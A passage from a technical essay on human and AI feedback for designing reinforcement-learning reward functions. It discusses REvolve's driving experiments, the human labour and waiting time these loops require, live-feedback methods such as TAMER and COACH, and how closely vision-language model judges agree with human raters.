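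A reward function can also overfit to the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for their toy task by how well an agent did when it trained on each one, once with a discount of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were nearly unrelated. They agreed on which of two reward functions was better only about 53 or 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. One reward function kept the agent fed for an average of 232,055 steps out of a million when the agent trained with DDQN, a common algorithm, but only 107 when it trained with A2C.

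Hazra and colleagues used a single learning algorithm for each task. An evaluator's preference for one car therefore reflects both the reward function and the algorithm that trained on it, and the same reward function might do badly with another algorithm. The test on unfamiliar roads doesn't address this, because it changed the surroundings but kept the same algorithm.

The problem matters less to somebody who only needs a car that drives well, and can use the policy and ignore the reward function, than to somebody who wants to reuse the reward function or read it as a statement of what people want from a car. Results will probably also be less extreme outside the study by Booth and colleagues, which used one small grid world and included many reward functions that no designer would choose.

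People who design reward functions by trial and error can also discard good ones. One expert tried a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN but then submitted one that scored 1,031. REvolve runs a similar risk because it trains policies with only one algorithm and discards reward functions whose policies do badly.

### Driving that only looks good

Evaluators see clips of 30 to 40 seconds, so the search may produce behaviour that looks good only for that long. They may also miss serious failures. If a car crashes in an average of one clip out of ten, which would be unacceptable on a real road, evaluators who watch a dozen clips still have a 28 percent chance of never seeing it crash.

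REvolve's results suggest this is a real concern. On the original road, the new evaluators rated REvolve's car only 11 points below the human driver, which implies they would choose it over the human about 48 percent of the time. In the busier environment, a car trained on the same reward function crashed or otherwise failed, on average, an eighth of the way through the run. The roads and policies are different, so this doesn't prove the evaluators were fooled. But even when people rate a car about level with a human driver, its reward function may not train a driver as reliable as a human.

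The results on the other two tasks are more reassuring. Average speed over 1,000 steps and whether a door is open would be hard to fake, and the policies trained with human feedback did better on those measures as well as in people's judgement. That is a good reason to keep an automatic measure alongside the evaluators, even where it is too crude to guide the search. For driving, the obvious addition would be to count crashes over many full runs and give the evaluators that number with the clips. Longer clips would help less, because they take more time to watch and would still seldom show a rare crash.

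The camera angle could also affect the feedback. Steering that looks smooth from behind the car might feel rough from the passenger seat. Hazra and colleagues mention feedback from first-person and third-person views as future work.

### Whose intent?

So far, "what people want" has meant what the evaluators chose overall. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 95 papers, most of which train language models on human feedback, and concluded that researchers in this field often treat preferences as stable, universal and objective. In many papers, the goal is "high-quality" output, with little discussion of whether people agree on what that is. Even researchers who acknowledge that feedback is noisy may try to extract a single preference from it. The survey covers text, and people probably disagree more about what makes text good than about whether a robot has opened a door. Driving style seems closer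 to text in this respect.

An Elo score relies on the same assumption. The 60 percent preference for REvolve's humanoid could mean that every evaluator leans slightly towards that runner and would choose it six times out of ten, or that six evaluators out of ten would always choose it and the other four would always choose the other one. The formula gives the same rating in both cases, but in the second, four people in ten get a robot they consistently like less. If evaluators judge some of the same pairs, a designer can use their choices to tell the two cases apart without extra labour. The designer could then train two policies, or at least know that the evaluators disagree.

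People may disagree because they want different things, even if none of them has judged badly. A passenger may want gentle braking, while the driver behind wants the car to keep moving and a pedestrian wants it to stop early. Collecting feedback from more passengers won't bring the car's behaviour closer to what the pedestrian wants.

The researchers' intent also counts. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers influence feedback even when they don't provide any, because they write the instructions. Hazra and colleagues, for example, chose the car's target speed of about 32 to 38 kilometres per hour. If an evaluator finds this too slow and marks speed as needing improvement, GPT-4 receives both that complaint and an instruction to keep to the target speed. REvolve has no rule for deciding which to follow.

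## How much human work and waiting does a run require?

In REvolve's driving experiment, ten evaluators each compared 20 pairs of clips per generation for seven generations, making 1,400 judgements in total. Hazra and colleagues call this "minimal human involvement" in the slides for their 2025 conference talk. This is fair relative to the amount of computing the run needed, but some other methods that learn from human choices need far less human time.

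### Most of a working week in front of a screen

Each clip lasts 30 to 40 seconds, and each judgement needs two clips. An evaluator who watches them one after the other spends 60 to 80 seconds per judgement, so the viewing time for the whole run is between

$$\frac{1400 \times 60}{3600} \approx 23 \text{ hours} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1400 \times 80}{3600} \approx 31 \text{ hours}$$

Playing both clips side by side would halve this to between 12 and 16 hours, although evaluators may want to replay a pair because they have to follow two cars at once.

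These totals cover only viewing time. Ticking the boxes would add almost four hours if it takes 10 seconds per pair. Evaluators also have to learn what to do. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), people trained a program to play Tetris, and the instructions allowed about 10 minutes of practice before a session of about 15 minutes. The same practice time for REvolve's ten evaluators would total less than two hours if the same people returned for every generation, or nearly 12 hours if each generation needed a new group. Somebody also has to find the evaluators, arrange the sessions and allow for breaks.

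Repeating runs probably adds the most human work. The 1,400 judgements cover one run on one task with one random seed. The REvolve experiments covered three tasks with two seeds each. If people judged all six combinations at the rate for the driving task, they would need 140 to 187 hours, or about a month of full-time work. This excludes the time of the evaluators who ranked the final policies.

But a finished reward function can be reused. When the researchers trained new cars on the two unfamiliar roads, nobody had to judge more clips to guide the training.

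### Two weeks of training, three hours of review

The length of a run is a separate matter, because ten people can watch clips at the same time. For a system like REvolve, which finishes training one generation before people review it, the elapsed time is

$$T = G \times (t_{\text{train}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{LLM}})$$

Here $G$ is the number of generations. The terms in brackets are the times needed to train one generation of policies, wait until evaluators are available, review the clips and get new programs from the LLM. The last three add up to the feedback latency, which is the time between a policy producing its rollouts and the feedback on them taking effect.

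Training for the driving task took about 50 hours per generation on 16 A100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), or about 350 hours over seven generations. Each generation has 16 policies, so each policy presumably had its own processor.

Ten evaluators working in parallel can each review 20 pairs in 20 to 27 minutes. If they start as soon as training ends and GPT-4 writes the next 16 programs within a few minutes, the run takes about 353 hours, or just under 15 days. Reviewing accounts for less than 1 percent of that time.

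Even one person could judge all 200 pairs in a generation without delaying the run much. Each generation would take them 3.3 to 4.4 hours, making the whole run 21 to 28 hours longer. So REvolve needs ten evaluators to keep the result from depending on one person's taste and to spare anyone from watching driving clips for four hours, rather than for speed.

The waiting term can be much larger than the reviewing term. Suppose the evaluators work from nine to five on weekdays, training starts on a Monday at nine, and reviewing and rewriting take half an hour per generation. If each generation trains for 50 hours, only two generations finish outside office hours, both on Sundays, and the whole run takes about 16 days. If each generation trains for 60 hours, every generation finishes in the evening or on a Saturday night and has to wait for the evaluators to return. The extra training adds only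 about three days in total, but the whole run takes eight days longer, or 24 days.

Standard RLHF can avoid most of this waiting. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the agent trains while people compare clips and the reward model learns from their choices. An Atari game took about a day of training and about five hours of human work. The human work could be done during that day, so the elapsed time for this design is closer to the longer of the two than to their sum.

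People can still disrupt such a system by working at the wrong times. Christiano and colleagues wanted many comparisons early in training and fewer later, with the rate halving each time the amount of training doubled. The contractors worked unevenly, and one strayed far enough from the schedule to make a simulated hopping robot progress erratically. If a contractor does a whole day's comparisons in one sitting, all of them cover the few things the agent was doing at that time.

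### When people become the bottleneck

In REvolve, training took more than a hundred times as long as the reviewing, so it accounted for nearly all of the run's length. If a fast simulator cut training to 10 minutes per generation, seven generations with ten evaluators would take 3.5 to 4.3 hours, and people would account for roughly 70 percent of that. Faster processors would then save little time. Halving the training time from 50 hours to 25 would cut the length of the original run almost in half, but halving it from 10 minutes to 5 would save only about 15 percent.

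Such speeds are realistic for some tasks. The planner in Language to Rewards, for instance, responds to a typed comment almost at once, so the speed depends on how fast the person reads and types.

A shortage of suitable evaluators can have the same effect even if training is slow. Most adults can say which of two cars drives better, but judging a robot that assists in surgery might require a surgeon. One surgeon who can spare an hour a week would need 23 to 31 weeks to make REvolve's 1,400 judgements. Training would take only about two of those weeks, leaving the processors idle for the rest.

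A laboratory that runs many tasks at once will run short of evaluators. With 50 hours of training per generation, a task running continuously completes 3.4 generations a week, and each generation needs 3.3 to 4.4 hours of viewing. That comes to 11 to 15 hours per task per week, so one person watching clips for 40 hours a week could keep up with about three tasks. A hundred tasks would need 28 to 37 such people. More processors wouldn't help, because policies would finish training faster than people could judge them.

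### Does RLHF need 650,000 clips?

The REvolve paper argues that RLHF needs far more human data than its own 1,400 judgements. For comparison, it gives a figure of 650,000 video clips and cites *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (2017), which is about training neural networks to recognise what people are doing in videos. That paper describes the Kinetics dataset, which then had 240,000 training videos. The 650,000 figure matches a later edition, which *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019) describes.

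The kind of data matters more than the mismatch in the citation. Kinetics consists of 10-second YouTube clips, each labelled with the human action it shows. The labels don't record which of two clips somebody preferred. The dataset is so big because it covers 700 kinds of action with at least 600 clips of each, or at least 420,000 in total. Someone who wants to train a car to drive smoothly doesn't need a dataset like that.

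The experiments by Christiano and colleagues are a better comparison, because people trained an agent by choosing between clips. The table below compares their numbers with REvolve's. Some of the times are estimates, based on the contractors' average of 3 to 5 seconds per choice.

| Task | Choices between clips | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard simulated-robot tasks | 700 each | 35 to 60 minutes |
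| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | less than an hour |
| Running on one leg | 800 | less than an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | 1,300 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Playing Atari games | 5,500 each | about 5 hours |
| REvolve's car | 1,400 | 23 to 31 hours |

REvolve used about a quarter as many choices as were used for an Atari game and twice as many as for a standard robot task. Other work on Atari used similar numbers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compares results from 3,400 and 6,800 choices. With 6,800, the score rose from 40 to 100 in Breakout but fell from 4,000 to 3,000 in Beamrider.

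RLHF for chatbots uses more data. The 2025 study of bias detection by Min and colleagues used 15,000 choices between answers. That is about ten times REvolve's total, but answering questions on any subject is a much broader task than driving a car, which is what REvolve was used for.

REvolve took the most human hours of the tasks in the table because its clips are so much longer. Christiano and colleagues, whose clips lasted one or two seconds, found that comparisons of longer clips helped training more per clip but less per frame of video. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, the time to judge a clip rose roughly in proportion to its length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this held.

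An evaluator who spends 70 seconds on a pair of REvolve's clips makes one choice and ticks a few boxes. In that time, one of the contractors would have made 14 to 23 choices.

Enduro is the closest match to REvolve, since it involves cars and needed nearly the same number of choices. The agent learned to stay level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it. But a viewer can tell whether two cars are level from a very short clip. REvolve's evaluators had to judge lane keeping, steering and turns, and two seconds of driving may not include a turn. In a direct test of the claim, evaluators would guide both methods on the same road for the same number of hours, and new evaluators would then compare the cars.

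### What the judging costs

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of their Atari experiments. Five thousand human choices took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing human feedback further would bring diminishing returns, because the two costs were already similar.

At the same wage, REvolve's 23 to 31 hours of viewing would cost about $170 to $225. The training used up to 5,600 processor-hours (16 processors for 350 hours). Even at an assumed $1 per processor-hour, that would cost $5,600, so the viewing would add only 3 or 4 percent. Evaluators would have to earn roughly $180 to $240 an hour for their labour to cost as much as the computing. The training is therefore the first place to look for savings in a run like this.

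This calculation understates the cost of human judgement because it assumes the minimum wage and leaves out time for recruitment, instruction and breaks. Hazra and colleagues recruited volunteers, so their wage bill may have been zero, but a company that runs the loop every week could hardly rely on volunteers. A surgeon might well charge more than $200 an hour, and at that rate reducing the number of judgements would matter as much as reducing the amount of training.

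### Scoring an agent while it acts

In both REvolve and standard RLHF, people see only samples of the agent's behaviour, so the agent can practise for ten times as long without creating more work for them. This isn't true if a person has to score every step.

Christiano and colleagues say that using human feedback directly as the reward is impractical when an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. REvolve's 112 policies trained for up to 50 hours each. If the simulator had run in real time, watching all the training would have taken up to 5,600 hours, about 200 times as long as the evaluators spent watching their clips.

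LLM-HFBF also needs a score for every recorded step. In the experiments, hand-written rules supplied these scores. Training lasted 10,000 steps, so a person who took 3 to 5 seconds to score each one would need 8 to 14 hours.

Some methods ask people to give feedback live, as the agent acts. The Tetris experiment by Knox and Stone introduced one of them, TAMER. The trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example with a button. From these signals, the agent learns a function $\hat{H}(s, a)$ that predicts how much the trainer will approve of action $a$ in state $s$. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

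$$a = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; \hat{H}(s, a)$$

TAMER relies on the trainer to consider an action's long-term consequences when approving it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would add up future rewards.

A TAMER trainer doesn't have to give feedback on every step. TAMER ignores steps that get no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or left. But the trainer still has to watch throughout, so the labour takes as long as the training.

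When the agent acts quickly, it is also hard to tell which action the trainer was judging. Knox and Stone found that people can label single actions when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. Slowing down a simulation may change the task, and a real helicopter can't be slowed down.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, encountered this problem with TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chooses among five actions every 33 milliseconds. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and by then the robot has made another 6 to 24 decisions. If it turns towards a ball and then drives forward, the trainer's approval of the turn may arrive while it is driving.

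TAMER deals with this by dividing the feedback among recent actions. In the TurtleBot experiment, it divided the feedback equally among the robot's decisions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, about 18 in all. If the trainer meant only one of them, the others receive credit or blame by mistake. This does little harm when the robot was repeating the same action, but more when it had just switched actions.

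MacGlashan and colleagues used a different correction in their method, COACH. It assigns feedback to the action the robot took a fixed number of steps earlier, here six (just under 0.2 seconds). Earlier actions also receive a share, which shrinks by 5 percent with each step back. If a trainer took 0.5 seconds to react, the action they meant would still get about 63 percent as much credit as the action six steps back. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out that COACH, unlike TAMER, doesn't weight feedback with a probability distribution over reaction times.

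COACH also offers a stronger reward of +4, for which the share shrinks by only 0.01 percent per step. The share halves after almost four minutes, which is longer than any of the training sessions, so pressing this button rewards practically everything the robot has done so far. The trainer used it after using a ball to lure the robot to a cylinder, to reinforce the whole sequence.

The right correction depends on the trainer and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that a delay of one step, just over a second, worked for a later version of COACH. *Deep TAMER* (2017) adapts TAMER to more complex tasks and spreads feedback over actions taken 0.28 to 4 seconds earlier. REvolve's car travels 10 metres per second at its target speed, so a four-second window would cover about 40 metres of road. A complaint about late braking could then fall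 partly on steps where the car had no reason to brake.

REvolve's evaluators don't face this problem, because they judge a clip as a whole after watching it.

For short tasks, live feedback can still require the least human work and waiting. The TurtleBot learned each of five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. The trainer was one of the researchers, and an outsider might need longer. With *Deep TAMER*, people trained each agent for 15 minutes, and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms failed to learn anything useful in the same time.

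### Fatigue, changing standards and mistakes

People who train an agent live tend to give less feedback as time goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues mention fatigue as one explanation. Another is that trainers stop praising what the agent already does well. We can't tell which is right from the number of button presses alone, but the difference matters when planning sessions, because a break would help only with fatigue.

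The second explanation has experimental support. MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people online to train a virtual dog, whose task was to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The participants rated each of the dog's moves from −50 to 50, but the researchers had programmed all its behaviour in advance. In the last of three rounds, every dog took an unnecessarily long detour around the green squares. People who had twice seen their dog walk straight through the green squares gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8. Those who had seen it take the same detour before gave that step −18.3, and those who had seen it take the best route gave it −10.8.

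The same step therefore earned praise or blame depending on what the dog had done earlier. REvolve avoids this drift by having evaluators choose between clips instead of scoring them.

Weaker feedback can undo what an agent has learned. Under TAMER, the TurtleBot first learned to stay still near a ball, through many quick presses of the reward button. It then learned to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. TAMER treats feedback as the value to predict, so a single press, where there had been many before, lowered the robot's estimate of how good it was to stay. A tired trainer who presses once instead of five times could cause the same problem. With COACH, any reward, however small, strengthens the action.

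People also make mistakes when they choose between clips. The 2018 study of Atari games found that annotators mislabelled between 5 and 10 percent of the comparisons. This had little effect in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes when they fitted their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those answers would be right by chance, so the assumed error rate is about 5 percent.

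Mistakes and inconsistency also increase the labour required. On the simulated-robot tasks, people had to make between one and two times as many choices as an error-free computer program to get the same result. In the Atari games, human choices often worked about as well as a set of computer-generated choices 40 percent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that one reason may be disagreement between contractors working on the same game.

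If REvolve's evaluators made mistakes at the rate found in the Atari study, 70 to 140 of their 1,400 choices would be wrong. Each new policy has only about a dozen comparisons, so on average about one would be wrong. Turning a win into a loss changes an Elo score by 32 points, which is often enough to decide whether REvolve keeps or discards a program. A neural network trained on thousands of choices can average out a single wrong choice much more easily.

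REvolve's evaluators may be more accurate than the Atari annotators because they see more of each policy, or less accurate because their attention wanders during the clips. Showing each evaluator two of the 20 pairs a second time would roughly measure their consistency and add 10 percent to the viewing time, or about two to three hours per run.

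## Can the human work be reduced without losing the person's intent?

The largest saving would come from having an AI model, instead of a person, watch the clips and judge the behaviour. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RoboReward* with a real robot arm on two tasks. Before training, the arm succeeded in 5 percent of trials at putting a toy monkey on a towel and 10 percent at opening a drawer. Training on a person's marks of success or failure for each attempt raised these rates to 75 and 90 percent. Training on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, raised them to only 10 and 45 percent. Training on scores from a smaller model, which Lee and colleagues had trained to score robot videos, raised them to 50 and 80 percent.

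The difference between 75 and 50 percent is five trials out of 20, so some of it could be luck. The human work was modest. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person marked at least 86 attempts per task. For a bigger job, such as REvolve's 1,400 judgements, there are options between full human review and none.

### The best and worst of six

In-context preference learning (ICPL), in which the LLM learns from examples in its prompt without being retrained, is designed to get more out of each human judgement. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write six reward programs per round. The system trains a policy on each program, and a person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. The next prompt includes the two corresponding programs, the values of their reward components during training, the training history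 of earlier winners, and another LLM's description of how each winner differed from the one before.

Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49. Watching takes less time than 49 comparisons would suggest, because a person can watch each video once and then choose. Thirty clips as long as REvolve's would take 15 to 20 minutes to watch.

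Yu and colleagues report that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer choices than methods that train a reward model. The human feedback was simulated by a program that made the choices using each task's own success measure. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much each choice helped GPT-4 write better rewards. On all seven of the harder tasks, GPT-4 without any feedback outscored the best reward-model method after 15,000 choices, although the version without feedback still used the success measure to pick the best of its 30 programs. Most of the saving must therefore come from GPT-4's existing ability to write rewards.

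In separate trials, five human volunteers guided ICPL on five of the tasks, without access to the success measure.

| Task | No feedback | Simulated preferences | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (0 is perfect) | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Scores were higher with feedback from real people than without feedback in all five tasks, but Yu and colleagues count only three as improvements, presumably because the humanoid and Allegro hand scores rose by about 1 percent. The test is slightly unfair to the volunteers, who had to pick the best policy from videos, while the best policy without feedback was chosen using the success measure. Still, 49 human choices seem to help less than 49 perfect ones.

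ICPL did better on a task that has no obvious measure, making a humanoid "jump like a real human". Most often, the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round of one trial, the volunteer passed over a robot that jumped this way and chose one that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. A measure of jump height would have discarded that robot. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its body before it jumped. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback. As in the Eureka study, all 20 compared the same two robots.

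ICPL still requires patience from the person. Training for a full experiment takes less than a day of computing, but the trials with volunteers lasted two to three days, with several hours between rounds. Each run also depends on one person's taste, and GPT-4 receives that person's picks of best and worst without any reasons. Yu and colleagues suggest adding written explanations.

### Learning from earlier corrections

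Systems that use written comments can similarly reduce human work by needing fewer comments. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), 35 people who were neither researchers nor engineers taught five kinds of simulated robot by chat. Google's PaLM 2 wrote reward code, and a fast planner like the one in Language to Rewards turned it into movement. The user watched, typed a correction if necessary, and marked the session as a success or a failure.

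Liang and colleagues then trained PaLM 2 further on 299 successful sessions, including the users' messages, so that it could predict how a conversation would continue. Before each reply, the new model generates eight possible continuations, chooses the one that reaches success in the fewest turns, and sends the user that continuation's first piece of code. In effect, it attempts the change that the user would otherwise have to ask for later.

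On tasks that were not in the training data, the reported number of corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9, or from 1.4 to 0.9 after excluding the user's opening instruction. These figures understate the gain because they leave out failed sessions, which take five or six messages each and became less common as the success rate rose from 39.4 to 66.3 percent. If failed sessions stayed that long after the extra training, the number of messages per successfully taught task fell from about 11 to 5, saving nearly six minutes per task at the median of 56 seconds per turn.

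The training sessions also took human time. If about 35 percent of them succeeded, as with the original model on the same tasks, there would have been some 560 failures alongside the 299 successes, and roughly 60 hours of chat in total. The time saved would make up for this after about 600 successfully taught tasks, which is plausible for a company with many users but not for a single laboratory project.

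The gain also has limits. In tests on two real robots, success rose from 54 to 75 percent, but successful sessions took 2.9 turns with either model. A second round of training on newer sessions brought no further improvement.

The model may learn what users usually mean instead of what a particular person means. Liang and colleagues labelled the most successful quarter of their users "top-user" in the training data, then had the model treat everybody as a top user. In a test on two of the robots, success on new tasks was 10.5 percentage points lower without this step. But somebody who means a smaller distance by "a bit to the left" than top users do may get the wrong movement. This person would at least notice, because the user decides when a session has succeeded.

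A correction takes about a minute in that system, but in a REvolve-style loop each one requires a round of training. Averaging half a correction fewer could therefore save about 25 hours on the driving task. It is an open question whether an LLM can learn to anticipate comments on videos of trained policies.

### Asking where the answer could change something

People can also skip comparisons whose answers are easy to predict. If one car leads another by 400 Elo points, people should prefer it ten times out of eleven, so their answer will usually match the scores. RLHF researchers often train several copies of the reward model and ask people about the clips on which the copies' predictions differ most.

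Disagreement is an imperfect guide to which comparisons to request. The outcome may be uncertain because nobody has compared the two cars or because they are equally good, and more comparisons don't help if they are equally good. For REvolve, it might be better to ask people to judge programs whose scores are close to their island's average, since the system uses that average to decide whether to keep them.

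Recent systems combine this idea with AI labels. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) starts with labels based on how well an image matches the task description, then sends selected pairs to an "oracle" (a source of trusted answers). The oracle's answers also improve the model that produces the initial labels. *Preference VLM* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports equal or better performance with up to 50 percent fewer human annotations. On related tasks, the adapted model needed 75 percent less new feedback.

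These are best-case figures and would probably be lower if the annotators were less consistent than the experiment assumed. *Preference VLM* also tested AI labels alone and got poor results. A filter meant to remove doubtful labels made the errors worse. The reward model may have already learned from wrong labels, which would make correct labels look doubtful.

An LLM could stop weak candidates before anyone watches them. In *LLMZero* (2026), which searches for good ways to train language models, an LLM compares each run with the best completed one every 15 minutes and decides whether to stop it. It ended 62.1 percent of runs early and saved an estimated 40 to 60 percent of processor use. If REvolve stopped the same share of its 16 candidates, about six would remain, and comparing every pair would take 15 comparisons instead of 120.

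There doesn't seem to be a published test of this on LLM-written reward programs, and it would be harder there. The runs in *LLMZero* share one measure of success, but each reward program has its own scale, so a car whose learning curve reaches 500 may be worse than one whose curve reaches 5. A hand-written measure would put the runs on one scale, but using it would also have stopped the run in which the humanoid bent both legs and stayed on the ground.

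### Comments on a car that no longer exists

Training can also continue while people review, which reduces waiting time but not labour. In the earlier example with 60-hour generations, starting the next generation before the reviews arrive could recover most of the six and a half days not spent on training. If reviewers are available immediately, this saves almost no time.

Feedback can mislead GPT-4 if it arrives after the behaviour has changed. Suppose evaluators complain about jerky steering in generation 3 while generation 4 is training, and GPT-4 has already doubled the smoothness penalty in one of the new reward programs. If the system attaches the complaint to the new program, GPT-4 may double the penalty again, and the car could then steer too slowly to avoid an obstacle. REvolve could avoid this because it stores each program with its own policy and feedback, so it can attach a late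 comment to the program the comment describes.

A choice between two clips stays valid for longer. If people preferred car A to car B, that remains true of those two cars, but it may no longer be useful. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this problem in RLHF. Choosing the clips with the most disagreement often means asking people about behaviour the current agent rarely shows, so their answers improve the reward model for situations the agent no longer encounters. The paper proposes asking about the current policy's behaviour instead.

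If people concentrate on recent behaviour, they may correct the reward model only on good driving. It may then give high scores to some earlier kind of bad driving, and the agent could drift back to it. Keeping some old comparisons in the training data would reduce this risk without taking more of people's time. Yu and colleagues propose training one agent continuously while the reward program changes. Evaluators would then wait less, but every comment would be about a policy partly trained on earlier programs.

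### How well do AI judges agree with people?

The AI judges here are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video as well as text. The RoboReward study tested 22 of them on 2,831 clips of real robots, each with a human-checked score from 1 (no progress on the task) to 5 (perfect completion). GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. The specially trained model was off by 0.67, only slightly better than GPT-5 mini at 0.69.

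GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had larger errors, 1.03 and 1.23, on the part of the test that used clips from actual robot trials scored by people. Accuracy also varied a lot between settings. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set of clips and 1.37 on another, so a judge that works well in one laboratory needs checking again in the next. Small differences in accuracy matter too, since Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which did poorly on the real arm, had an average error of 0.91. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

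Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, agreed with the majority of human raters on 92.0 percent of 600 pairs of AI-generated videos in *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) and on 87.67 percent of 300 such pairs in *Loupe* (2026). The question was mainly which video better matched a description, so this high agreement doesn't show that the model can tell which of two robots moves better.

*NextMotionQA* (2026) is closer to that question, because it compares Gemini 3.1 Flash with people on clips of human motion. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for single actions, 0.35 for combinations of actions, and 0.10 for details of how separate body parts moved. For combinations, the model still ranked whole methods in the same order as people did, though it was unreliable on individual clips, but for body parts its ranking was wrong too.

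In the loops covered here, an AI judge could probably tell that a humanoid is running, but it may be less able to give feedback about specific body parts, such as "its arms barely move" or "it leans too far forward." Human feedback may therefore be more necessary in later rounds than in early ones.

AI judges also differ in how often they count an attempt as a success. In *LIME* (2026), four AI models judged the same attempts at a camera-motion task. All four ranked the same method first, but its success rate was 48 percent according to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52 percent according to GPT-5.6 Sol and about 72 percent according to two smaller Qwen models. The next two methods were 2.6 points apart under Gemini, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them in the opposite order. An AI judge is therefore more reliable for identifying a clear winner than for ranking methods with similar scores or measuring how good a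 policy is.

Some agreement figures are also easier to achieve than they look. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests a driving judge on 862 pairs that GPT-4 labelled and people verified, excluding pairs without a clear preference. In *DriveCritic* (2025), people preferred the path a human driver had taken in 608 of 663 pairs that traded lane keeping against progress. A judge that had only learned to recognise human driving would be right on 92 percent of those pairs.

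### From still images to criticism of a video

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model on choices made by a vision-language model (VLM). The VLM receives a written description of the task and two still images from the agent's training. It first describes and compares the images, then in a second step chooses one or answers "no difference". The system drops pairs without a choice. The rest of the method works like standard RLHF. On six of seven simulated tasks, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on error-free choices computed from the environment's reward.

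Wang and colleagues checked the AI choices against that reward rather than people's opinions. The choices were more often right than wrong, and errors were most common when the two images showed similar progress. A still image is enough to show whether a drawer is open. For three of the tasks, the researchers made the robot invisible to focus the model on the object, which meant the model could not judge how the robot moved.

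Later systems often show the model only a little more. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the first, middle and last image of each segment, because 30 images would take much longer to process. In a 30-second driving clip, those images would be 15 seconds apart, and the model would miss a swerve between them. In *PRM-as-a-Judge*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,800 cases and asked whether a robot had moved closer to its goal or further away between two moments. Several models trained on robot recordings beat general-purpose ones, especially when the change was small.

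Researchers disagree about what to ask the model, as they do about what to ask people. Wang and colleagues got better results from choices than from scores, while *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings make better use of the model. Some answers are wrong with both methods, and *GoalLadder* (2025) points out that the error rate is unknown, which makes it hard to train a reward model that doesn't learn the mistakes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* limits the effect of wrong answers by using AI choices only to learn a potential, which can neither spoil nor correct the environment's reward.

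An AI model can also write the comments. Eureka's training statistics can show that a reward component never changed, but not that the robot waddles. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), a VLM watches a video of a simulated body and criticises its movement, and an LLM rewrites the reward code in response. The VLM's prompt lists the current reward terms and their weights, which probably makes its comments easier to turn into code but may also make it more likely to miss faults that no existing term covers.

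In *ROOT* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews the rollouts during the search, but three other models, which are not given the code or the training curves, do the final scoring. People also compare some of the results. Using separate judges is a sensible precaution, because a search guided by one model's ratings will tend to find behaviour that this model overrates. The scoring models also receive facts from the simulator, since a movement can look right while the feet touch the ground in the wrong pattern.

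### What an AI judgement costs

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) estimates that one call to GPT-4 costs 1 to 10 cents and takes 1 to 10 seconds. At that price, 1,400 judgements would cost $14 to $140, or twice as much with the two-step method from *RL-VLM-F*. Paying people the minimum wage to do the viewing would cost $170 to $225, so using GPT-4 could save little money or even cost more. The price of a call could be higher for long videos and lower with newer models.

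The larger saving from AI judges is in time. Even if run one after another, 1,400 calls would take between 23 minutes and 4 hours, and the model is available at any hour. This speed and availability matter most to a laboratory that runs many tasks at once.

### Sixteen candidates, four for people to compare

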